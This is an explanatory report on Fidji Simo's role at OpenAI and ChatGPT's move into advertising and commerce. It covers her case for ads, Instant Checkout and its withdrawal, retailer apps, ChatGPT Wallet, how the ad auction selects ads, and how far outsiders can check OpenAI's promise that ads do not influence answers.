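# Fidji Simo and OpenAI's move into advertising and commerce in ChatGPT

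## Fidji Simo's role at OpenAI and her case for advertising

Fidji Simo is a French technology executive who ran the applications business of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, from August 2025 until she went on medical leave in April 2026. In those months OpenAI added shopping to ChatGPT, opened it to other companies' apps and began showing ads in it. Simo signed the January 2026 post that set out OpenAI's principles for ads. She said the most important principle was that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. People still dispute whether a chatbot can keep its answers independent of the advertisers who help pay for it. Simo also gave the fullest public account of why OpenAI wanted ads.

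### Who pays for ChatGPT

Anyone can use ChatGPT for free, with usage limits. People who want more can pay for Go at $8 a month in the United States, Plus at $20 or Pro at $200, and organisations can buy Business or Enterprise plans. Go offers ten times as many messages, file uploads and images as the Free tier, and a longer memory of past conversations, according to PPC Land, a trade site on digital marketing. OpenAI started showing ads on the Free and Go tiers, but not on the more expensive plans.

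Each free user adds to OpenAI's costs because a chatbot has to compute every answer afresh on expensive chips, whereas an ordinary website can serve one more reader for almost nothing. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025 and used computing power that cost an estimated $9 billion or more. The computing figure includes the cost of serving paying customers, and OpenAI did not say how its users divide between free and paid plans, so outsiders cannot work out the cost of the Free tier alone. In February 2026, Simo said that users without a subscription cost the company the most, according to MediaPost's *Simo: How OpenAI Ads, Adult Mode Will Work*. She expected the cost to grow as ChatGPT moved from answering questions to acting for people unprompted.

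### Search ads and feed ads

Most online advertising follows one of two models, and Simo's case depends on the difference between them. When someone searches for "waterproof hiking boots", the search company can sell bootmakers space next to the results. It can match the ad to the query while knowing little else about the person. People scrolling through Facebook or Instagram haven't searched for anything, so the company picks ads using a profile of what they have clicked on, watched and liked, and it can show them more ads the longer they scroll. Feed advertising therefore rewards a company for holding people's attention and gathering their personal data.

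Search advertising depends much less on either, but the best result for the user may be one that earns the search company nothing. In 1998, before they had an advertising business, Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, warned that ads often made search engines less useful and led the companies running them to favour advertisers, according to the Catalan newspaper Ara (2025). This conflict may matter more for a chatbot than for a search engine, because the user gets one answer and no list of links to compare it with.

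### From Facebook to OpenAI

Simo worked at Facebook, now Meta, from 2011 to July 2021 and headed the Facebook app for her last two and a half years there, according to Paoli (2025), in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo says Meta's team didn't anticipate risks of AI products*. The trade publication Storyboard18 describes her as a key figure in Meta's mobile and video advertising. Tech Rundown's newsletter *OpenAI Spent $1 Billion on Tools That Optimize... Ad Load* also credits her with leading the launch of ads in Facebook's News Feed, though it is a weak source. In August 2021 she became chief executive of Instacart, the American grocery delivery company, where she took the firm public and built up its advertising. Instacart's ads are closer to search ads than to ads in a social feed, since its customers are already shopping.

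She joined OpenAI's board in 2024. On 7 May 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that she would become CEO of Applications and report to him, in a message that OpenAI (2025) published the same day. She started in August. Altman kept research, computing and safety, and Simo took over nearly everything else: ChatGPT, the video app Sora, the coding tool Codex, sales to businesses and, in time, ads. Her title later changed to "CEO, AGI deployment" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the human-level AI that OpenAI aims to build). By then, according to Hinchliffe's *Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI* (2026), she oversaw more than half of the company's workforce. The advertising decision should not be treated as hers alone, because Altman had said in his May 2025 message that he would "stay closely involved with key company decisions."

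### How she argued for ads

Simo published her first statement of purpose, *AI as the greatest source of empowerment for all*, before she started work at OpenAI. In it, Simo (2025) argued that a new technology can spread power widely or concentrate it among people who already have money and connections. She thought the outcome for AI depended on making it accessible everywhere and "affordable to everyone". She compared this to Instacart. Paying someone to do the grocery shopping felt like a luxury in 2012, but better logistics and pricing made it a routine purchase for ordinary families. She did not mention advertising.

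The essay supplies the premise for Simo's later case for advertising. If the benefits of AI depend on everyone having it, and many people cannot or will not pay, the money has to come from somewhere else. In the essay, Simo also wanted people to use ChatGPT for second opinions on their health, for guidance on debt and investing, and as a coach through grief or a career setback. A lot depends on the answers in these conversations, and they are among the last that people would want a sponsor to influence.

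Work on ads began within weeks of her arrival. Heath (2025) reported in *OpenAI is looking for an ads chief* that by late September 2025 she was meeting candidates, including some former Facebook colleagues, to lead a new team that would bring ads to ChatGPT. She was more guarded in public. According to Storyboard18's summary, she told WIRED that autumn that ads work best where people show strong commercial intent, and that ChatGPT already received many shopping questions. She said OpenAI first had to get its shopping experience right and had nothing to announce. She also thought that people resent the use of their personal data more than the ads themselves.

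OpenAI announced its advertising plans on 16 January 2026. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), Simo wrote that ads would let more people use the company's tools "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay." She listed five principles, including keeping answers independent of advertising and not optimising for time spent in ChatGPT. In a post on X that PPC Land reproduced, she put the independence of answers first.

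The test began in the United States on 9 February, and two days later the journalist Alex Heath published a long interview with Simo, *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red* (Heath, 2026). She told him she expected ChatGPT's ads to look far more like Google's, which respond to what a person wants at that moment, than like the Facebook system she had helped to build. She said the model would have no information about an ad on the screen unless the user asked about it, and that ads would stay a minority of OpenAI's revenue "probably forever". In the same interview she complained that "ads get a bad rap" and said the point of the money was to "continue serving billions of users that level of intelligence", as MediaPost quoted her.

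The Google comparison helps with the worry about engagement, because a business built on intent has less reason to keep people chatting for the sake of it. But such a business still faces the conflict that Brin and Page described. Simo's answer was to separate ads from answers, and users have to trust that OpenAI does this. The comparison also fits only part of the January plan, which was to choose ads from the current conversation, as a search engine uses a query, but also allowed personalisation that users could switch off, which is closer to the feed model. Some of the people building the system came from Meta, which uses that model, according to The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices*.

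### Altman's "last resort"

Less than two years earlier, Altman had argued nearly the opposite. At Harvard he said that he hated ads, that combining them with AI was "uniquely unsettling", and that they were a "last resort" for OpenAI's business. His reason was that ads "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company serving that user. Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a "last resort" business model* (2026) dates the talk to October 2024, but May 2024 is the better date because Harvard University (2024) reported on his visit that month. In remarks collected by Search Engine Land, he also said he liked that people who paid for ChatGPT knew advertisers had not influenced the answers.

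Altman later softened and came to think there was probably "some cool ad product" that would leave users better off. He also spoke warmly of Instagram's personalised ads, which makes Simo's preference for the Google model look like her own emphasis rather than a settled company view. Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Is Spiraling*, connects Altman's change to slowing growth in paid subscriptions while OpenAI kept losing billions of dollars a quarter. Simo's explanation was that OpenAI wanted to give more capable AI to people who do not pay. Both explanations can be true, because a company with plenty of subscription income would have had less need to find another way to fund its free users.

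Simo did not fully answer Altman's original objection, at least in these statements, because his objection was about incentives. A rule that keeps ads out of answers bars the company from acting on an incentive but doesn't remove it.

### What ads buy for free users

The core of the access argument is sound. Without ads, someone else has to cover the cost of every additional free user. Showing ads to people who will never subscribe can bring in money, and that income grows as their number does.

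The benefit to free users is less clear. Simo offered them free access, which they had already had since ChatGPT launched in 2022. She also offered fewer limits, which would be a gain, but she did not say how many extra messages they would get or commit any share of ad revenue to the Free tier. The more generous allowance on Go does not show that ads benefit free users either, because OpenAI had already brought that tier to 171 countries before it announced any ads. In a second post on the same day, OpenAI wrote that ads would help it "keep ChatGPT available at free and affordable price points", as Goldman (2026) noted in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*. That is a more modest claim than expanding access. On this reading, ads keep the free service from shrinking, which may well be true, but only OpenAI has the figures to check it.

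The argument is weakest for Go subscribers, who pay and still see ads. The best defence is that ads keep the price down to $8, but Simo did not say what Go would cost without them.

She also left out other ways to fund access. Altman had described one at Harvard, where richer customers would pay enough to support everyone else. Simo called the subscription and enterprise businesses "already strong", and by August 2026 OpenAI expected business customers to bring in half of its revenue by the end of the year, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026). How much free use those customers could fund depends on costs that OpenAI has not published, and charging them more to fund it would risk losing them to rivals.

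Cheaper plans for poorer countries are another possibility, and Go began as something like this. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced it to a trial in India at 399 rupees a month. OpenAI could also earn commissions on purchases, as it hoped to do with its Instant Checkout feature, and Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed other funding schemes. Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini chatbot app, but it could afford to wait because its advertising business elsewhere brings in $265 billion a year. OpenAI has no such business to draw on, which seems to be the best reason to think some advertising was hard to avoid, though Simo did not make this argument.

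Her prediction about revenue has held so far. After the Cyber Monday sales of 2026, ads were generating revenue at an annualized rate of $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That is 15% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, though it extrapolates from a busy shopping season. The prediction may not hold "forever". Analysts on EMARKETER's *AI Assistants That Sell You Things On The Side* were already debating whether ads could reach $100 billion by 2030, five times OpenAI's total revenue in 2025.

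Advertising's share of OpenAI's total revenue is a poor measure of the pressure ads put on ChatGPT's answers. Free-tier users pay no subscription, so ads may bring in most of what OpenAI earns from their conversations, even if ad revenue is small compared with its sales to businesses.

### Her leave and her successors

On 3 April 2026, less than eight months after she started, Simo told staff she was taking several weeks of medical leave because of a relapse of a chronic illness. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, took over the product teams. Jason Kwon, the strategy chief, Sarah Friar, the finance chief, and Denise Dresser, the revenue chief, split business and operations, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). In May OpenAI made Brockman's control of product strategy permanent, though it still expected Simo back.

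On 9 July Simo announced that she would become a part-time adviser instead of returning to the job, and Brockman, Friar and Kwon split her duties. OpenAI did not plan to hire a replacement, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure* (2026), which cites CNBC. Simo was still an adviser when Dresser left in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

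Simo's active tenure therefore covered the search for an advertising chief, the launch of Instant Checkout and its withdrawal as a standalone feature, the opening of ChatGPT to outside apps, the January principles, and the first two months of the American ad test. Most of the advertising growth came afterwards. By the end of August, OpenAI had tens of thousands of advertisers and was opening its self-service ad sales to India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa.

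Simo's statements are good evidence of what OpenAI's leadership intended in early 2026 and of the reasons it wanted the public to hear, but weak evidence of how the company has behaved since. Altman's Harvard remarks show how quickly such a position can change, even when the person who took it stays in the job. Simo's argument about access has lasted better than his position did. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026), published seven weeks after she stepped down, repeats that advertising helps keep ChatGPT available to people who do not pay. The independence of answers is also a written company principle. Her comparison of the ads to Google's and her "probably forever" were podcast remarks, not company principles, and the people who now run the business never committed to them.

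## Shopping in ChatGPT: Instant Checkout, its withdrawal and retailer apps

On 29 September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans on the Free, Plus and Pro plans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. OpenAI planned to charge the merchant a fee on every sale. The fee raised the question of whether ChatGPT's answers would be independent, more than three months before the company published its advertising principles. Simo said that autumn, soon after the launch, that OpenAI had to get shopping right before it turned to ads. OpenAI removed Instant Checkout in March 2026, after few people had used it.

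### How a purchase worked

Before Instant Checkout, ChatGPT could recommend products, but users had to pay on the merchant's website, much as they do after a Google search, according to Fortune (2025). Instant Checkout let them pay within the conversation. OpenAI's launch post, *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), describes the steps.

When a user asked for something like the "best running shoes under $100", ChatGPT showed products from across the web, with a "Buy" button on those that supported Instant Checkout. The user tapped the button, confirmed the order, shipping and payment details, and paid with a card on file or another method.

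ChatGPT then sent the order to the merchant through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard that OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe. The protocol sets the format of the messages, so a shop can take orders from an AI assistant without rebuilding its systems. ChatGPT passed on only the information the merchant needed to complete the order, including a payment token that stood in for the customer's card and worked only for a set amount at that merchant. The merchant could accept or decline the order. If it accepted, it charged the customer through its usual payment provider, shipped the goods and handled any returns.

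OpenAI charged merchants what it called a "small fee" on each completed purchase. It said the service was free for users and that the fee did not affect their prices, but it did not say how much the fee was.

### Ranking and the sales fee

OpenAI also wrote that product results were "organic and unsponsored, ranked purely on relevance to the user." It said that the fee did not influence the results and that products with Instant Checkout got no preference. But it also said that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked the merchants by factors such as availability, price, quality, whether the merchant was the primary seller, and whether it had enabled Instant Checkout.

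These statements are compatible if ChatGPT chose the products first and the shops second. Enabling checkout would then not affect which running shoes a user saw, but it could affect which shop came first for a given pair. OpenAI said this would "optimize the user experience", and a quicker purchase is convenient. But the merchants that offered checkout were also the ones paying OpenAI a fee, so ranking them higher would tend to raise OpenAI's income too. OpenAI did not say how much weight checkout carried. If it only broke ties between equal offers, users lost nothing, but if it counted for more, it could have sent them to a more expensive shop.

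A sales commission creates a conflict of interest even without advertising. OpenAI earned a fee when a user bought through Instant Checkout, but not when the user bought elsewhere or bought nothing. If the fee was a percentage of the price, OpenAI also earned more from expensive goods. The ranking system could come to favour paying merchants without anyone at the company intending it. Engineers might test two versions and keep the one that led to more completed purchases, which could well be the one that ranked those merchants higher.

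The commission was still better for users than paid placement in one respect, because OpenAI earned nothing unless the user bought something, which gave it a reason to recommend shoes the user would want. Its interests were more likely to conflict with the user's over where to buy the shoes, or whether to buy any.

### Apps, and suggestions that looked like ads

At its developer conference in October 2025, OpenAI released the Apps SDK, a set of software tools that let other companies build services that run inside a ChatGPT conversation. Retailers could use it to design their own shopping experience instead of fitting their products into OpenAI's template. Instacart, Target and several online travel agencies were among the early partners, according to Retail Insight Network. In November Target announced its app, which would let shoppers buy several items at once, a feature Instant Checkout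 did not yet support.

On 14 October, Walmart (2025) announced that it would use Instant Checkout and that its customers would soon be able to "simply chat and buy". Its chief executive, Doug McMillon, said that something more personal would soon replace the search bar and the long list of results.

ChatGPT could also suggest apps unprompted. In early December 2025, users posted screenshots of suggestions that had nothing to do with their conversations. In one widely shared case, a Pro subscriber was discussing a podcast featuring Elon Musk when ChatGPT suggested connecting the Peloton fitness app. Many people took these suggestions for ads. OpenAI staff denied this on X, saying no money was involved, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company was not running any live ad tests. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, agreed that anything that feels like an ad needs careful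 handling, wrote that "we fell short", and said OpenAI had turned off this kind of suggestion while it made the model more precise.

OpenAI was probably right that the Peloton suggestion was not an ad, since companies normally pay for ads and no public evidence has emerged that Peloton paid. But users could not check this from the screen, and an unpaid suggestion can still benefit OpenAI later if it takes a share of the app's sales.

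OpenAI still planned to suggest some apps. When it announced a fuller Instacart app that same month, it said ChatGPT would suggest the app "when users mention food, recipes, or meal ideas." Such a suggestion is more relevant than one for a fitness app in a chat about a podcast, but it may be harder to recognise as promotion, since someone who asks for a recipe has not necessarily asked where to buy the ingredients.

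### Why OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout

At launch, OpenAI said that more than a million Shopify merchants were "coming soon". The first few, including Glossier, Spanx and Skims, went live almost two months later, according to Shopifreaks' *Select Shopify stores are now live on ChatGPT* (2025). By early March 2026, about a dozen were live, according to The Information. Shopify had told the research firm Forrester that the number was closer to 30 and rising, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*.

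OpenAI found that people researched products in ChatGPT but did not buy them there, according to Search Engine Land. The shortage of merchants must explain some of this, because shoppers could only use Instant Checkout with merchants that offered it. Etsy and Walmart are better evidence of what shoppers wanted, since both offered plenty to buy. Etsy had put millions of items on sale, but a spokesperson said it had not seen a large volume of orders, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026). ChatGPT was more useful to Etsy as a source of visitors to its own site.

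Walmart, which offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout from November, gave the most specific figure. According to Goodwin's *Walmart*, Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive vice president, told WIRED that the share of shoppers who bought was a third as high inside ChatGPT as among those who clicked through to Walmart's website. Danker thought customers disliked paying for one item at a time because they worried about getting five separate boxes, and many already had other things in their Walmart cart.

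The Walmart figure warrants some caution because, as far as the company's public statements show, it did not run a controlled experiment, and people who click through to a shop may already be keener to buy. Walmart also had reason to prefer sales on its own website, where it can show customers more goods. But Etsy's experience and OpenAI's decision to drop the feature are both consistent with the figure.

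Retailers had other complaints. In October an executive at a large specialty retailer told Modern Retail that Instant Checkout would need live stock tracking, coupons, loyalty schemes and store pick-up before it was ready. It never got those features. Etsy's spokesperson said the company mostly saw Instant Checkout transactions after they had happened, while an app could provide data on shoppers earlier, according to Retail Insight Network. It is unclear whether this advantage for Etsy would also benefit shoppers.

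OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Five days earlier, OpenAI and Amazon had announced a partnership that included a $50 billion investment by Amazon. Weak sales are enough to explain the decision, though the timing suggests the partnership may have contributed. On 24 March, OpenAI wrote in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide" and that merchants would use their own checkouts while it worked on helping people find products. This explanation fits the retailers' complaints but doesn't mention the lack of sales. TechInformed reported that OpenAI's documentation still listed the feature as available to approved partners, so it may have survived in some form.

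This record is good evidence of what shoppers and merchants did, but not of whether ChatGPT's rankings were neutral. Sales could have been just as low whether the ranking was fair or favoured merchants who paid the fee. To find out, a researcher would need to compare the order in which ChatGPT listed shops for the same product before and after one of them enabled checkout, with prices and stock unchanged. Nobody appears to have published such a test while the feature was widely available.

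### How checkout moved to the retailers

After March, ChatGPT helped people find products, and retailers took the payment. Shopify told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that its merchants' own websites opened in a browser window inside the ChatGPT mobile app, or in a new tab on a computer. But Shopify promised merchants in an email that buyers could "complete purchases inside ChatGPT", according to Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026).

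Larger retailers built apps for ChatGPT. Walmart's opened on 24 March and let customers link their Walmart accounts, use their loyalty benefits and pay through Walmart. Sephora announced an app with loyalty rewards and planned to add checkout later, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). The Lowe's app sent customers to the Lowe's website to pay. By March Instacart also sent customers to its website, although OpenAI had promised in December that people could pay in the Instacart app without switching tabs.

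OpenAI's March post did not mention a fee on these purchases. If OpenAI charges none, the commission incentive is mostly gone from this part of ChatGPT. But the change made the supply of product data more important. Retailers including Target, Best Buy, Nordstrom and The Home Depot had begun using the Agentic Commerce Protocol to send OpenAI product feeds, which are regularly updated files of what a shop sells. They could also use it to send promotions.

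When Instant Checkout launched, OpenAI's Michelle Fradin said richer product data would give a merchant the best chance of being chosen, according to Goldman (2025) in *How OpenAI and Stripe’s latest move could blow up online shopping*. Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* that by September 2026 ChatGPT was taking more of its product picks from sources connected to product feeds.

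An innocent explanation for this shift is that ChatGPT can make better recommendations when it has current prices and stock levels. But a small shop that sends no feed could still lose its place to a large retailer that does, even if the shop has the better product. A user who sees results described as "organic and unsponsored" would probably not expect them to depend on which companies had connected their catalogues to OpenAI.

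### Agents that can pay

OpenAI returned to payments in June 2026, when it announced a partnership with Visa, though neither company knew yet what it would look like for users, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). On 13 November it launched ChatGPT Wallet, built with Visa, Mastercard and American Express. Wallet lets "dots", OpenAI's AI agents that carry out tasks for users, pay for things online. OpenAI offered it first to Pro subscribers in the United States.

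The user adds a card to ChatGPT Wallet once. Before each purchase, they review the items, total and card, and approve the payment with a check such as a fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026). *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) states that businesses can accept the payment with their existing systems. This avoids the slow merchant sign-up that held back Instant Checkout.

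A shopping agent still needs the retailer to give it access. Amazon blocks outside shopping agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), and United Airlines said in November that it would stop agents from booking tickets. Other sites may block agents by accident or flag their purchases as fraud. An agent may therefore miss the best offer because it can't buy from the shop that has it, regardless of what OpenAI earns from the sale.

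OpenAI is not taking a cut of Wallet purchases for now, according to CNBC reporting cited by Constantin. The company also expects that people will eventually let their agents buy things without approving each purchase, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Instant Checkout users chose from a selection of products, but an agent with a standing budget could pick both the product and the shop without showing alternatives. If OpenAI then brought back a commission, users would find it much harder to notice an agent favouring the shops that paid one.

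## How ChatGPT's ads work and what OpenAI has promised

OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, less than a month before it withdrew Instant Checkout, and by October its ad programme covered 89 countries. OpenAI says a separate system chooses the ads and has no part in writing the answers. The company does not appear to have broken any of the principles it published in January, though it has since expanded ads well beyond the first test. Outsiders are least able to check the most important principle, that ads do not influence answers.

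### The five principles

OpenAI set out its principles on 16 January 2026 in the post Simo signed. Some of them are much firmer commitments than others.

Under "mission alignment", OpenAI commits to advertising only in ways that widen access to AI and serve its mission of making sure AGI benefits everyone. It is hard to think of an action that would clearly breach this commitment.

OpenAI's "answer independence" promise is much stricter: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI added that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, and that it always labels ads and keeps them separate. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's responses are driven by usefulness and "never" by advertising. This promise is broader because it also rules out answers shaped by a wish to please advertisers in general, even if no particular ad influenced them. OpenAI did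 not give users a way to check either promise.

"Conversation privacy" means that OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells user data to them. OpenAI itself still uses the conversations to choose ads. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, the technology writer Battelle (2026) described this as a promise not to sell people's data but to "lease it in aggregate and target you personally."

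Under "choice and control", users can turn off personalisation and clear the data used for ads. OpenAI also promised always to offer a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid tier, but did not commit to a price for it. When the test began, Free users could also opt out of ads by accepting fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI mentioned no such option for Go subscribers, who would have to upgrade to Plus to avoid ads.

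The last principle, "long-term value", is that OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. The part about time is specific and addresses the main worry about feed advertising, but it does not rule out optimising for clicks and purchases, which OpenAI's ad system now does.

The January post also described OpenAI's plans for the test, any of which it could later change without breaking its principles. OpenAI planned "to start" with ads at the bottom of answers. "During our test", it would show no ads to users who said they were under 18 or who it predicted were, and none near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics.

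### How OpenAI chooses an ad

Suppose an adult on the Free tier asks ChatGPT for help with a potluck dinner, an example OpenAI used. While ChatGPT writes the answer, the ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and uses them to find ads that might fit. A language model trained for the task then reads the chat and proposes candidate ads, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), which summarises an account OpenAI published in October. This model interprets what the user wants over several messages, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), so an ad could reflect a budget the user mentioned earlier.

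Next, the system removes ads that break its rules, duplicate one another or have run out of budget, and it scores the rest for relevance and likely engagement. An auction, not the language model, decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays. A final check can block an ad that looks inappropriate or arrives too late. The winning ad appears below the answer with a "sponsored" label, the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description and an image. A different model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

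The system always uses the current conversation to match ads. If personalisation is on, it can also use the user's past chats and ChatGPT's memory (details it keeps about the user between chats). According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help article for advertisers, advertisers cannot choose which conversations their ads appear in, but they can supply "context hints" describing the subjects, keywords or kinds of chat that suit their product. The hints guide the matching, but they do not work as exact keywords or guarantee that an ad will appear.

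In *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, Asad Awan, one of OpenAI's advertising leaders, told the newsletter aiadeconomy that OpenAI has to do the matching because it doesn't share the conversation with the advertiser. This protects users, because in many auctions for ad space on the web, the seller sends details about the visitor to every company that might bid.

Some information could still leak when a user clicks. A jeweller might aim one group of ads at conversations about buying an engagement ring on a small budget and add a tracking code to the link. The jeweller could then guess that anyone who arrived through that link had probably had such a conversation, without seeing the conversation itself. In February OpenAI said it would have guardrails against narrow targeting, which should make such guesses less precise.

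### The auction and the bill

OpenAI sells ad space through what it calls a relevance-weighted second-price auction, but it has not published the formula. In the textbook form, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the highest result wins. Suppose advertiser A bids $5 per click with a relevance of 0.4, and advertiser B bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. A scores 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 and B scores 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, so B wins despite the lower bid. B pays only what it needed to match A's score, 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50 per click.

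Users benefit from this if relevance means that the ad suits what they asked for. But ad companies often base much of the score on the chance of a click, and multiplying that chance by the bid per click gives the revenue the company can expect from showing the ad. OpenAI writes that it selects ads on "expected relevance and outcomes" and tries to maximise value for both advertisers and users, but it does not say how it weighs their interests against each other.

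At first, advertisers paid per thousand views. In May, OpenAI added per-click bidding and a self-service Ads Manager (OpenAI, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). Advertisers can now also ask the system to look for people likely to buy or sign up, though they still pay per click for many of those campaigns.

OpenAI needs information from the advertiser to find out who buys. It can get this through the OpenAI Pixel, code on the advertiser's website that reports what visitors do there, or the Conversions API, which lets the advertiser's own systems send the same kind of record. The advertiser gets back totals for views, clicks, spending and sales. OpenAI's privacy principle covers what advertisers learn about ChatGPT users, but not what OpenAI learns from advertisers, which may include what a person bought on another website after leaving ChatGPT.

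### What outsiders can check

According to OpenAI's October account, the models, services and code that handle ads are separate from those that write answers, so a failure in the ad system does not delay an answer. If the account is accurate, this separation rules out the crudest kind of influence, in which the model adjusts its answer to suit the winning ad.

Outsiders can test parts of this by recording the traffic between the ChatGPT app and OpenAI's servers, which could show whether the ad arrives separately from the answer, what tracking code comes with it and what the advertiser's page reports after a click. They can also study which users get ads, as *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) does in a large-scale analysis of the Free and Go tiers. These methods can reveal a mislabelled ad or an undisclosed flow of data, but not what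 happens inside OpenAI's servers or what the model learned to favour in training.

ChatGPT could favour advertisers even when no ad is on the screen. If OpenAI trained it on feedback that rewarded clicks, or chose between two versions of the model partly by their ad revenue, the bias would be in the model itself, and the traffic would look the same as before. Comparing answers on the Free tier with answers on an ad-free plan might not reveal the bias either, because both could come from the same model. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly notes that users cannot tell from an ad's label whether someone has adjusted the answer above the ad.

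No public evidence suggests that OpenAI has done any of this. In May, Awan told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). This is closer to an assurance about training than the January principle is, but outsiders can't verify it. It is also narrower in one respect, because it covers only the model, while answers also depend on the instructions and search results the model receives.

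A menu on each ad includes an "Ask ChatGPT" button, which gives the model access to that ad so it can assess the product using information it has about the user. "I think that will reinforce neutrality," Simo said in her February podcast interview, according to MediaPost. She expected some advertisers to dislike the button, but she also expected it to push them to improve their products or their messages.

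She has a point, because few companies selling ad space offer customers a second opinion on the ads. The button also lets outsiders test ChatGPT for bias. They could ask it about a few hundred ads, ask about the same products in chats without ads, and check whether it is less critical of products when they are advertised. But the button only helps users who press it, and a model that answers frankly about an ad when asked could still favour advertisers in its ordinary answers, where users have no reason to be suspicious.

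### From test to worldwide business

OpenAI first charged about $60 per thousand ad views, but the price fell to $25 within ten weeks, according to *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026). Advertisers reported that people clicked on 0.91% of ads, according to *Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), by the marketing agency Digital Applied. If that rate was typical, a click cost about $6.60 at the first price and $2.75 at the second. OpenAI now suggests that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click.

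Revenue still grew, and in less than six weeks the American test reached an annualised rate of $100 million. Six weeks at that rate comes to less than $12 million, though some reports treated the full $100 million as money already earned. OpenAI moved into Canada, Australia and New Zealand after March, and by 11 August it had added the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. A week later it announced an expansion to 31 European countries (*ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026). On 31 August it said that the annualised rate had reached $1 billion and that most campaigns now used bids based on clicks or results.

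At $25 per thousand views, $1 billion a year would pay for about 40 billion views, or less than one ad a week for each of ChatGPT's billion or more weekly users. The real number was higher if prices had kept falling, but this estimate suggests that most conversations had no ad. OpenAI also had more ad space than it could sell, so in the autumn it signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic, whose software advertisers use to buy space on many websites, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels* (2026) notes that OpenAI still decides which ads appear and where.

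The Information was still reporting price cuts in October, so the latest figure, an annualised $3 billion after Cyber Monday, probably owes more to additional advertisers, countries and ads, and to the holiday season, than to higher prices. OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030, according to Stan. It could hardly reach that by showing each user less than one ad a week in the original format, as it did at first, so it has a strong reason to keep adding formats and places to put them.

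### OpenAI's evidence on trust

On 26 March, a little over six weeks into the test, OpenAI wrote that it was seeing "no impact on consumer trust metrics", low dismissal rates and steadily more relevant ads. It cited these results as a reason for expanding to other countries. But it published no figures and did not say what the metrics were, how many people it had measured or whether it had compared them with users who saw no ads.

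OpenAI has added little since. At the Cannes Lions advertising festival in June, its ad chief, David Dugan, said the share of people dismissing ads had halved since launch and that ads had not measurably changed how people used the app, according to the agency Noble Studios. In August the company wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience "have remained strong", again without numbers.

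The claims are plausible, since most users were seeing few ads, but they are weak evidence, partly because the data are missing. People may dismiss fewer ads because the ads have improved or because they have stopped noticing them. More importantly, a trust metric measures whether users trust ChatGPT, not whether that trust is warranted. If ads slightly biased the answers, most users would have no way to notice, and their trust would stay just as high.

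### What has changed since January

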